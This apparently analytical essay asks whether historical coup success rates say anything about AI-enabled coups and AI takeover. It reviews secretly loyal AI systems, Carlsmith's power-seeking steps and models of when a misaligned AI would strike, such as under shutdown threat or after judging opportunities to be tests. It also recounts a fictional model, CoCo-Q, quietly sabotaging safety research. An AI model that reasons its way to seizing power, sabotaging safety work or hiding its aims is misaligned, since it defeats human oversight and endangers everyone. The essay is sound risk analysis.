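Marinov and Goemans (2014) report in *Coups and Democracy* that the great majority of successful coups before 1991 installed lasting rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections. They attribute the change to international pressure after the Cold War, noting that the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold elections after their coups.

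A successful coup can lead to military rule or to elections. After the 1967 coup in Greece, the colonels stayed in power for seven years. In Mali in 1991, Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré overthrew a long-serving dictator, and he handed power to an elected president the following year. Touré was later elected president himself and served until a coup removed him in 2012.

Of the successful coups against dictatorships in 1950–1989, 14% led to democracy within two years, compared with 40% in 1990–2015. New dictatorships were more common in both periods, following 56% of the earlier coups and 50% of the later ones. Most of the rest replaced the leader without changing the regime.

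These figures exclude coups against elected governments. Democracies often recover quickly after a coup, so including these coups would raise the share that end in elections, but the recovery is not evidence that the coup helped democracy. The 40% figure doesn't show that coups cause democracy either, because many dictatorships without coups also democratized after the Cold War. When researchers compared years with and without a recent coup within the same regime, they found a statistically significant link between coups and new dictatorships, but not between coups and democracy.

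In Niger, coups in 1974 and 1996 created dictatorships, while those in 1999 and 2010 led to free elections. In 2010, soldiers arrested President Mamadou Tandja, who had dissolved the National Assembly and extended his own term. The junta held elections early the next year, and a former opposition leader became president. Elected governments then ruled until the presidential guard overthrew President Bazoum in 2023.

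Recent coup leaders have also held elections without giving up power. Mahamat Déby in Chad, Brice Oligui Nguema in Gabon and Mamady Doumbouya in Guinea all won presidential elections that their own governments organized.

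## Would the historical rate hold for people who use AI to seize power?

Every recorded coup needed many people's cooperation. Plotters needed soldiers to follow orders, other units to stand aside, and officials and workers to keep the country running afterward. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could take over these roles, so a small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy.

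They have in mind AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, political strategy, hacking and similar work. One of the three main dangers they see is that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. For example, a president might insist that military robots follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief, and the threat of war might rush the decision.

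Another danger is that someone at an AI company could train a system that appears to serve everyone but secretly favors one person. If the company used that system to help build later ones, the system could pass its hidden loyalty on to them, and eventually to military systems.

The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan a coup, build weapons or break into military computers.

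Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers depended on much more advanced AI than existed then. The first two also require governments or armies to rely heavily on AI.

### How small a force is enough?

An army wouldn't have to be fully automated for this to matter, because small forces have taken power before. Davidson and colleagues give three examples from Erica De Bruin's book on preventing coups: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 in Ghana in 1981.

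Gabon is a poor example because French troops restored President Léon M'Ba within days, so the coup counts as a failure under the seven-day rule. It also took place in February 1964, not 1963, the date given in the paper. The other two coups succeeded.

A small force wins a coup only if the rest of the army doesn't stop it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson applies this to military AI, saying that a plotter could win if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

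But human officers stay out of a coup because they are afraid or unsure who will win, whereas an AI system would stay out only if its training led it to. If the other 90% resisted unlawful attacks, the plotter would be badly outnumbered. The loyal systems' behavior in a crisis could therefore matter more than the number of systems the plotter controls.

### Which advantages would plotters keep?

**Winning over undecided soldiers** would probably matter less. In Singh's theory, soldiers join a coup when they expect others to join. A robot that always obeys the president, or always refuses illegal orders, would act the same whatever it expected others to do, so the coordination game between officers would disappear. Most of the contest would happen earlier, when people decide whose orders the robots will follow.

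Copies of the same AI system would also tend to act alike. Suppose a plotter needs at least 10 of 20 units, and each has a 30% chance of joining. If the units decide independently, he gets enough of them about 5% of the time. If all 20 run the same software and make the same choice, his chance is 30%. With a 70% chance per unit, the figures are 98% for independent units and 70% for identical ones. Identical systems therefore help plotters with poor odds and hurt those with good odds. The real difference between AI and human units would be smaller, because human officers also copy each other.

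Rank would still help people with formal authority over automated forces. Elite officers already succeed far more often than combat officers, and automation could widen this gap, since a captain who could once persuade his company to follow him might no longer have any soldiers under him.

However, people with no rank could also become dangerous. Davidson thinks the staff who shape an AI system's goals would be especially well placed to insert a hidden loyalty. Powell and Thyne would not count an attempt by an AI company's chief executive to seize power as a coup, because he is not part of the state. Such attempts have few precedents. Davidson mentions the American fruit company behind a coup in a "banana republic", but he knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to take power. He suggests that this is because manufacturers need soldiers to operate the weapons and because armies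 buy from several companies, but AI could remove both obstacles.

A president would find it easier to seize power than a company executive would, because he could openly demand AI systems loyal to him and claim a legal right to them. His attempt would be a self-coup, and by most counts self-coups succeed more often than ordinary coups.

**Control of broadcasts** could become more or less valuable. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army whose officers all rely on the same AI adviser. Whoever controlled the adviser could use it to tell every officer at once that the army supported the coup. Officers who knew that their colleagues used the same adviser would expect them to have heard the message too. This would create the common knowledge that plotters once needed a radio station to produce.

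On the other hand, once people know that AI can fake a general's face and voice, a television appearance proves less. That would hurt governments as well as plotters. King Juan Carlos's broadcast in 1981 might have reassured fewer Spanish officers if they had suspected it was fake.

**Counterbalancing** would need a new form, and the closest equivalent to rival armed forces is buying military AI from several companies. Davidson suggests that one company's system could control a robot while another's could shut the robot down. The two systems could also check each other for hidden loyalties. If each had an independent 10% chance of secretly serving the same plotter, the chance that both did would be 1%.

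Davidson and colleagues warn that this independence might not be real, because several suppliers might use the leading company's AI to design their products. One hidden loyalty could then spread to all their products, and the chance that both systems were compromised would again be close to 10%.

The reason counterbalancing works would also change. De Bruin found that rival forces resist coups largely because they expect a new junta to disband them. An AI system need not have that motive, so its designers would have to train it to resist coups. The company that sells it might have a similar motive, though, because a competitor's coup could put the company out of business.

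AI would affect other features of coups in different ways:

| Feature | In past coups | If AI replaced human helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing the leader | Attempts succeed more often | Probably similar, unless the leader is the plotter |
| No threat of force | 85% succeed | Perhaps less telling, since a robot army could deter resistance without an open threat |
| Crowds against the coup | Researchers disagree about their effect | Probably weaker, since robots might disperse crowds that soldiers would not |
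| Foreign troops helping the government | Can defeat an attempt, as in Benin in 2025 | Similar in most countries, but unlikely in a nuclear-armed one |

AI might change what happens after a coup more than whether it succeeds. Davidson describes a junta in Ghana that gave up power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied. A junta that could replace striking workers and reluctant officials with AI would have less reason to give up power. The seven-day rule would not capture this difference.

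### More attempts or a higher success rate?

Better tools for plotters could lead to many more coup attempts without raising the success rate much. Plotters act when their chances are good enough for them, so if tools improve everyone's odds, some people who would otherwise have done nothing will also try.

The following table uses the earlier example, in which chances of success are spread evenly from zero up to some maximum and plotters need at least a 50% chance:

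| Highest chance of success | Attempts per 100 opportunities | Success rate | Successful coups per 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 55% | 9.1 | 52.5% | 4.8 |
| 60% | 16.7 | 55% | 9.2 |
| 80% | 37.5 | 65% | 24.4 |

If AI raises the highest chance from 55% to 60%, the success rate rises by only 2.5 percentage points, but the number of successful coups nearly doubles. A country in the first row has no coup attempts, so its record would not show that better tools could soon make an attempt worthwhile.

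Davidson makes a similar point about psychology in an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. People with no chance of seizing power have little reason to think about it, and others might notice if they did. If AI made a coup feasible, some of them might start to consider it. He thinks the most likely plotter is someone who keeps looking for a bit more influence and only realizes late that they could take over.

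This is also why Davidson and colleagues think safeguards could work even if a determined leader could remove them. Many potential plotters may be opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came along.

There are reasons to expect the success rate itself to rise and reasons to expect it to fall. Using AI could give plotters two advantages that would raise it. First, plotters who don't need to recruit anyone can wait longer for a good opportunity. In the earlier example, a 10% risk of discovery made it a mistake to wait a week for better odds. If working with AI instead of human conspirators cut that risk to 1%, waiting would raise a plotter's overall chance of success from 50% to 54.5%. Second, he might be able to test how an AI system would react to a coup, whereas a colonel who sounds out another colonel risks arrest.

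But secrecy might not last. Davidson points out that someone could develop a new test for hidden loyalties years later and run it on a stored copy of an old system. A plotter who feared this might move early, even with a lower chance of success.

A larger prize could also lower the success rate, because people might accept worse odds if AI could keep them in power indefinitely and spare them from sharing it with allies. But Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, points out that heads of AI companies already live comfortably, so they have a lot to lose.

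Finally, the first people to try an AI-assisted coup would have no earlier cases to learn from, so they could badly misjudge their chances. Those who overestimated their chances would be the most likely to act. A good AI adviser might correct such mistakes, but a plotter would have to trust its advice on something nobody had done before.

AI therefore seems more likely to increase the number of attempts than to greatly raise the success rate or to greatly lower it. This assumes that AI improves plotters' odds gradually. If one group suddenly gained an overwhelming advantage, its chance of success could be far above the threshold at which it would act, and the historical rate would be a poor guide.

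### Too few coups in rich democracies

Davidson considers the United States the most important case, but the coup record offers very little evidence about rich, long-established democracies. Attempts failed in France in 1961 and Spain in 1981. Neither is a very good match, because France was fighting a war in Algeria and Spain had been a democracy for only a few years. Even if every attempt had a 50% chance of success, two attempts would both fail a quarter of the time. South Korea's failed self-coup in 2024 may be a better match, but at the same odds, three attempts would all fail one time in eight.

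We therefore can't calculate a useful success rate for these countries. Using the worldwide rate instead would mean relying mostly on attempts in poorer countries with weaker institutions. It would also ignore the possibility that coups are rare in rich democracies because almost nobody there has had a good chance of success.

The rarity of attempts is more informative. Suppose 25 rich democracies had two attempts between them in 75 years, or about one for every 940 country-years. At that rate, one such country would have about a 2% chance of an attempt over 20 years. If half of attempts succeeded, its chance of a successful coup would be about 1%. These numbers are illustrative, but anyone who gives a higher estimate has to justify the difference with arguments about AI.

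Davidson's own estimate is higher. In August 2025 he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up", and gave no time frame. Four months earlier, he had told 80,000 Hours only that he wasn't confident the risk was below 1%. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought it was a fair bit higher than 1%.

The 10% is the chance that someone attempts a coup and succeeds, which is different from the success rate of attempts. It could come from a 20% chance of an attempt and a 50% success rate, or from a 50% chance of an attempt and a 20% success rate. Davidson explained his figure by imagining two steps with a 40% chance each. Roughly, someone would have to attempt something egregious before society put safeguards in place, and then the plan would have to work. Together, these give 16%. He added that the total might be higher because either a company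 or a government could do it.

Davidson's second step, read literally, implies a 40% success rate, not far below the historical rate. But he chose these numbers on the spot to explain a guess, so the similarity is not evidence that the historical rate applies here.

### Defenders would have AI too

Filan asks why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a coup. Davidson answers that plotters would look for situations where others can't. If the government controls the hardware of a robot army, for example, its opponents can't install their own software on the robots, however good that software is.

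If the plotters' opponents can also use AI, their chances depend heavily on how far behind their AI is. Davidson thinks a delay of six to twelve months in releasing new models could leave a large gap if AI were improving quickly. Politicians might also ignore the AI they have, especially if it warned them about something as strange as a hidden loyalty. These are good reasons to doubt that opponents would automatically keep up, but they don't show that plotters would always be ahead.

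Davidson and colleagues recommend giving legislators, auditors and other independent groups access to powerful AI before a crisis begins. They also recommend buying military systems from several suppliers and making sure no single person can command enough of those systems to stage a coup. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson adds that AI systems could follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people, which would help maintain a balance of power.

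Sharing access is risky because the same hacking ability that helps a defender find a weakness helps an attacker exploit it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend securing the most important systems before widely sharing tools with this ability.

Filan worries instead that AI which always follows the law could make governments too stable. American independence was illegal under British law, and an army that never broke the law might have prevented it. Davidson agrees that a simple rule to follow the law could make the existing order too hard to change. He suggests that AI might instead weigh broader principles in a constitutional crisis, but that would make it easier for a clever plotter to argue that his coup was justified.

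### Would the plan work?

One of several disputable assumptions behind the argument is that a single AI company might get far ahead of the others. If several companies remained about equally capable, none would have exclusive access to the best systems. Davidson thinks a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, because the first company to automate its research would speed up before its rivals did.

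A plotter also might not be able to trust his own AI. Filan argues that an executive who created an AI that seemed secretly loyal to him should worry that it was only pretending. Even a 5% chance of this might deter someone with a pleasant life. Davidson replies that the company might have much better tests than outside auditors, and that companies may deploy such systems widely anyway. But he accepts that executives who took the danger seriously would be more hesitant.

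Davidson himself raises the most practical difficulty for a company coup. A real army would use hundreds of different AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, not identical robots running a single program, and military reviewers already look for foreign sabotage. Keeping secret control of all those systems might be impossible. This is a much smaller problem for a president with open authority over the armed forces, so it makes company coups less likely but does little to rule out self-coups.

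Wiblin asks whether people raised in stable democracies would be willing to stage a coup, and whether somebody would expose them. Large groups have kept serious wrongdoing secret before. Davidson gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests. But that secret eventually came out, and a coup would give insiders a stronger reason to speak up. Davidson answers that one person with enough AI might not need any insiders.

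Davidson still thinks a coup probably won't happen, mainly because power is widely distributed today and almost everyone who has some of it would lose from a coup. They can agree on safeguards if they act before AI makes their cooperation unnecessary.

### What Claude Mythos changes

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own and carry out multi-stage cyberattacks.

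This makes one part of the argument less speculative. An attack on important computer systems used to require a team of skilled people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plan. With a model like Mythos, a smaller group could do more damage and could time the attack for a political crisis.

However, disrupting a country is much easier than ruling it. Plotters who shut down a government's communications would still need soldiers to obey them, or at least not to resist. Hackers could take direct control of an army only if it already depended on autonomous weapons, which Mythos does not supply. For now, such a model seems more likely to encourage coup attempts, or to help a conventional coup survive its first hours, than to replace the army.

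Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If others later build similar models, attackers will have fewer weaknesses to exploit.

But the arrangement also let one company, Anthropic, decide who could use the model and whose systems it would help protect first. That is a mild form of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues. Even if Anthropic chose well, plotters would have reason to pressure or infiltrate any company that controls access to such a model.

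## What can coup frequencies say about an AI system seizing power for itself?

Davidson and colleagues describe AI-assisted coups, in which people use AI to replace the soldiers and officials they would otherwise have to recruit. In an AI takeover attempt, AI systems would seek power without a human leader, to pursue goals their developers never intended them to have. Researchers call such systems misaligned.

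In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra describes an AI takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". If a takeover would resemble a coup, the success rate of past coups might serve as a first guess at how often AI takeover attempts would succeed.

### The step from harm to lasting control

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, split the danger into six steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

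| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
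| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith considered these numbers tentative. With low and high guesses for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

The fifth step most resembles a successful coup. Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far short of defeating humanity. If AI improves gradually, people might contain even very harmful systems. But a world that had already let AI do that much damage would be in serious trouble, so he put the probability of this step at 40%.

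Carlsmith's 40% covers all harmful power-seeking by AI systems taken together, whereas the coup success rate is per attempt. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one success. His figure also applies only after AI has caused enormous damage, while the coup datasets include attempts that collapsed within hours.

Replacing his 40% with the coup rate of 50% would raise the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%. Even if this step were certain, the total would be 12.8%, because the other steps also have to happen. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate steps. To get there by changing only the fifth step, he would have had to raise it above 78%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about other steps too.

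### From one capital to the whole world

A coup counts as a success if the plotters hold one government for seven days, which is far less than ruling the world. Idi Amin's 1971 coup in Uganda met that standard, but after he sent troops into Tanzania in 1978, the Tanzanian army counterattacked and drove him from power.

Suppose an AI system began by taking over a single state, as coup plotters do. It would then have to keep that state, overcome everyone else who could stop it, and make its control permanent. The next table gives two made-up sets of probabilities, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded:

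| Step | Modest advantage over humans | Very large advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over one state | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps it for a year | 60% | 95% |
| Overcomes all rivals elsewhere | 5% | 80% |
| Makes its control permanent | 50% | 90% |
| **All four** | **0.75%** | **34%** |

The first number in both columns comes from the success rate of coups, yet the totals differ by a factor of about 46. Changing that number from 30% to 70% would change either total by a factor of only 2.3. Most of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if we knew exactly how often coups succeed.

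Each success in such a table is also evidence about the system, so it should affect the estimates for later steps. Suppose half of all possible systems are strong and have a 90% chance of success at each of four steps, while the other half are weak and have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives a 6% chance of passing all four. The correct answer is 33%, because a system that has passed the first step is probably strong. Carlsmith warns of a similar mistake, failing to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

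An AI system might not start by seizing a state. Carlsmith's list of possible routes to power includes hacking, acquiring computing power, and earning money by selling useful services. AI systems could also take power without any single system winning. Carlsmith compares humanity's possible position to that of chimpanzees, who have little control over their fate although no one human rules the world. Coup data can't provide even a starting estimate for these routes.

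### Chile and Mexico as precedents

Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses Chile's coup of 11 September 1973 as a precedent for a sudden loss of control to AI. (Ze Shen Chin is not the John Chin of the Colpus dataset.) President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973. Six months later the military overthrew him, ending 46 years of democratic rule and beginning a violent dictatorship that lasted 17 years.

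Chin uses the case to illustrate how an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful group with different aims, in a way that is hard to prevent or reverse. Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but thinks an AI system might one day organize something similar remotely. Chin argues only that this is possible and does not estimate how likely it is.

Chile's dictatorship also lasted about three times as long as the average coup leader stays in power. But General Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988 and gave up the presidency in 1990, so the loss of control was not permanent either.

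The Chilean government had a warning before the coup of September 1973. On 29 June a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace, and loyal troops under the army's commander, General Carlos Prats, defeated it. Prats resigned in August. His successor, Pinochet, had seemed loyal in June but headed the junta in September. The June victory was a poor guide to the next attempt because the forces that had protected Allende changed sides.

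*Precedents for the Unprecedented* offers a rival precedent to coups by comparing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with European conquerors. Hernán Cortés defeated the much more numerous Aztecs with a small expeditionary force, through good timing, terror and alliances with peoples the Aztecs ruled. A superintelligence might have a far greater advantage in foresight than Cortés had.

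Cortés's conquest of the Aztec Empire is a closer comparison than a coup for an AI system that acts as an outsider with better technology, and the conquest had lasting effects. But Cortés is famous because he won, so a base rate for such conquests would also have to include similar expeditions that failed, and choosing which ones are similar enough would take judgment.

Cortés failed at first. He lost many men when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, but he returned to besiege it the following year, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. A colonel whose coup fails usually ends up dead, in prison or in exile, but an AI system with copies on many computers might get another chance, as Cortés did.

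### No coup has disempowered humanity

One could also use the coup record to argue that AI takeover is very unlikely. None of the 491 attempts through 2023 permanently disempowered humanity. If each had an independent chance *p* of doing so, the chance of seeing no such outcome would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁹¹. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/491) ≈ 0.0061,

so the formal 95% upper bound is about 0.6% per attempt.

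But none of the plotters was trying to disempower humanity. They wanted to rule a single country, such as Bolivia or Sudan, and had no means of doing more. The fact that none of the 491 coup attempts disempowered humanity is therefore no evidence about whether a more capable AI system could do so.

The bound of 0.6% and the success rate of 50% come from the same 491 events and differ only in what counts as success. Someone arguing about how likely AI takeover is can therefore choose whichever figure supports their view.

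Even if the lower figure were correct, it would not be very reassuring. If each of 100 independent attempts had a 0.6% chance of success, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one would succeed.

### When would an AI system act?

The launch threshold applies to AI systems too. It is *C*/(*B* + *C*), where *B* is the gain from success and *C* the loss from failure, so the expected success rate depends heavily on the stakes:

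| Loss compared with gain (*C*/*B*) | Launch threshold | Attempts that fail if it acts at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 in 10 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |

An AI system with little to lose would try to seize power even at poor odds and mostly fail, while one with a great deal to lose would wait for good odds and mostly succeed. So a success rate near one half for human plotters gives little reason to expect the same rate for AI, unless the stakes are similar.

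The last column assumes that the system's odds improve gradually. If a new model had a 95% chance of success where the previous one had 2%, every threshold between those figures would give the same result, because the old model would never try and the new one would try with a 95% chance of success.

Much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes such an overwhelming advantage. In a later essay, Carlsmith observes that such an advantage makes an AI system's decision simple, because it can ignore the possibility of failure. He thinks a very rapid rise in AI capabilities could produce such a system, but he is not convinced that it will, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help guard against the stronger one.

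Without that advantage, an AI system's decision whether to seize power depends on much more than whether power would be useful to it. Carlsmith concedes that some of his earlier work was too vague about this. He compares the AI system to an employee who could steal $10 million but would have to live on the run afterward. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job. Developers could try to change any of these factors in an AI system, as well as its chance of success.

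### The threat of shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models one of these factors mathematically. An AI system receives a reward *r* in each period it keeps running, and humans shut it down in any period with probability *s*. It values a reward one period later at a fraction γ of the same reward now. If it cooperates, its expected total is

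*r*/(1 − γ(1 − *s*)).

If it takes over immediately at a cost *K*, it can never be shut down, and its total is

γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *K*.

With γ = 0.99, a 1% risk of shutdown per period and a reward of 1 per period, cooperation is worth about 50 to the system, and takeover is worth 99 minus the reward lost in carrying it out. So the system gains from a takeover unless that loss is more than about 49 periods of reward.

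Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, which removes the very thing that coup data measure. But the model is easy to extend. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, costs nothing in itself, and leaves the system with no further reward if it fails. With the same γ, the system should attempt a takeover if 99*q* is greater than the value of cooperating:

| Risk of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Lowest chance of success worth trying |
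|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2% |

An AI system that expects to keep running would need excellent odds before trying to seize power, but if it expected to be switched off soon, it would try at almost any odds. Officers who fear a purge are in a similar position to the system facing shutdown. The 51% in the second row results from the numbers chosen for the table, so its closeness to the coup success rate is a coincidence.

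The table also shows that if developers shut down suspicious systems more often, they protect people from those systems but give the remaining ones less to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the result a security dilemma, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI anticipates that humans might shut it down.

Goldstein (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, using a theory of why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Bargains are hard to keep if one side's power is growing quickly, because that side may later break its promises. They are also hard to reach if neither side can judge the other's strength, and AI capabilities are difficult to measure. Poor information could also lead an AI system to attack when its actual chances of winning are low.

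All this applies only to a system that aims to keep running or gain power. In Saklakov's model, a system whose goals include a large enough penalty for harming people never attempts a takeover, whatever the risk of shutdown.

### Paying AI not to rebel

Developers could also raise the launch threshold by giving AI systems something to lose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying them, letting them spend the money largely as they like, and training them to be risk-averse, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before.

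Forethought's main example is a system that values wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). This value never exceeds 1, even if the system owns the universe. If it had a 50% chance of taking over and thought there was a 51% chance that humans would pay it, an offer of $394 would persuade it to cooperate. As a continuing wage, that is about 10 cents a day. A system that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the resources in the universe to cooperate.

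If the system were 90% sure of getting the $394, it would rebel only if its chance of a successful takeover were at least about 88%. Humans could discourage many more attempts by keeping their promises than by offering a little more money.

If deterrence worked, AI takeover attempts would become rarer, but a larger share of them would succeed, because only systems that were very confident of success would still try. A high success rate could therefore be a sign of good deterrence.

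The proposal is limited because a system that is nearly certain of victory has no reason to accept payment that it considers less certain. Forethought hopes to make deals with weaker systems first and use their help to make later systems safe. Forethought also admits that developers lack precise control over what AI systems come to want, so the systems might not have the attitude to risk that the plan needs.

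### Gamble now or wait?

A misaligned system with poor odds might still try to take over if it expected no better opportunity. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* makes this argument about systems of roughly human ability. Humans may discard such a system after testing it, and more capable successors probably won't share its goals, so even a small chance of success could be worth taking. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that the risks of waiting could lead to attempts by earlier and weaker systems than one would otherwise expect.

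Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) describes the opposite behavior in a fictional scenario. A misaligned model called CoCo-Q knows it has little chance of overpowering even the company that built it. It quietly sabotages some safety research but never finds an opportunity worth the risk of getting caught. Nine months later the company deploys a stronger misaligned model, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover.

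Both could be right, depending on how likely the system is to be replaced while it waits. Suppose it has a 1% chance of taking over now, waiting would raise that chance to 3%, and being replaced would be as bad for it as failing. It would then do better to wait if the risk of being replaced in the meantime is below two thirds, and to act now if the risk is higher.

But it might also leave the takeover to its successor. If the successor had a 50% chance of taking over and a 10% chance of sharing its goals, doing nothing would give it a 5% chance of getting what it wants, which is better than 1%. A system that wanted power only for itself would gain nothing from its successor's takeover, so it would have more reason to attempt its own.

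Redwood Research doubts that early AI systems could easily arrange for a successor to share their goals. The developer would already have failed to give the early system the goals it intended, and that system would have to succeed at a similar task in secret. This makes early systems good candidates for a deal in which they reveal their misalignment in return for some lasting benefit.

Unlike a plotter who is still recruiting allies, a deployed AI model may get no stronger before its developers replace it, so it has a reason to risk an early attempt. But it also has a reason to wait, because people may give it more access as they come to trust it.

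In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that an AI system would judge its chances reasonably well. Early systems may not, because they would have no earlier cases to learn from, and neither would the first people to try an AI-assisted coup.

### Would early failures serve as a warning?

Carlsmith expects that people will probably catch relatively weak AI systems seeking power. These "warning shots", as he calls them, could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements, just as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer nuclear power plants. Rulers who survive a coup also tend to strengthen their defenses.

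He gives three reasons why warnings might not be enough. First, people may see the problem without knowing how to solve it. For example, a system penalized for lying may learn to tell only lies its developers can't detect. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so warnings may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. Third, some companies or governments may keep going despite the warnings because they expect to profit or fear falling behind.

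Carlsmith compares the last problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions remained a serious problem decades later. An AI takeover attempt might be easier to recognize and to blame on someone, which would make a quick response more likely. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that experts disagree about whether people would detect misaligned AI before it was in control.

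A long series of failed attempts could even be misleading. Forethought points out that an AI system may suspect that any apparent opportunity to take over is a test. Suppose 80% of such opportunities are tests, which always end in failure, and attempts succeed 60% of the time when the opportunity is real. A system that couldn't tell the difference and tried every time would succeed in 12% of its attempts, so developers who counted them all would underestimate its chance of success when the opportunity is real.

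A lack of attempts is hard to interpret too. It could mean that AI systems do not want to take over, or that they are waiting like CoCo-Q.

### Should anyone start from one half?

The case for using the coup rate is that it is based on hundreds of real struggles for power, while most estimates of AI takeover rest on theory and judgment. Coup plotters usually work inside the institution they attack. They hide their intentions, use equipment entrusted to them, and depend on how other parts of the system react. A misaligned AI working for a government or an AI company could be in a similar position.

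The coup record also gives reason to doubt confident predictions that an AI's attempt to seize power would succeed or that it would fail. Combat officers succeed in 29% of their attempts despite their weak starting position, and elite officers fail in about a quarter of theirs.

A starting estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because later evidence can correct it. Suppose new evidence about an AI system is nine times as likely if its attempt to seize power would succeed as if it would fail. That evidence raises a starting estimate of a 50% chance of success to 90%, and one of 20% to 69%. The gap between the two estimates shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21, and more such evidence would narrow it further.

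The first argument against applying coup frequencies to an AI system is that recorded coups set humans against other humans of similar intelligence. Neither side could think much faster than the other or run thousands of coordinated copies of itself, so more data on coups would not show how an attempt with those advantages would go.

The 50% figure is also suspicious because someone who knew nothing about AI takeover might guess it, given that an attempt either succeeds or fails. Citing 491 coups makes that guess look much better supported than it is.

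The objections are decisive against using coup frequencies to estimate whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, since no coup plotter attempted anything similar. They are weaker for narrower questions, such as whether an AI system of roughly human ability could take over one government by using that government's own forces. If such an attempt is already under way, one half is a reasonable first guess at its chance of success, but information about the particular system should quickly replace that guess.

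### What to examine in a particular case

The coup literature is more useful for deciding which information to look for. The features that matter in coups suggest questions about AI:

| In coups | Question about an AI system |
|---|---|
| Elite officers succeed far more often than combat officers | Which computers, weapons and decisions does it already control? |
| Undecided units join the side that seems to be winning | Would other AI systems help it, resist it or do nothing? |
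| Rival forces protect rulers if they would lose from a coup | Do the systems that monitor it have different developers and different goals? |
| Plotters who fear a purge accept worse odds | What does it expect to happen if it does nothing? |
| Foreign troops sometimes rescue a government | Who could still intervene if the company or government lost control? |

Carlsmith notes that similar training methods could give AI systems from different developers the same faults, so having several developers may offer less protection than it seems to.

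The number of attempts also matters. A country can recover from a successful coup, and Bolivia still holds elections after losing 11 governments to coups. Humanity by definition could not recover from a permanent loss of power, so it would have to stop every serious attempt. As with coups, even if each attempt has only a small chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attempts, though more slowly if the defenders learn from each failure.

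The risk also adds up more slowly if the attempts are not independent. If a thousand copies of one model tried the same thing on the same day and failed for the same reason, that would be closer to one attempt than to a thousand.
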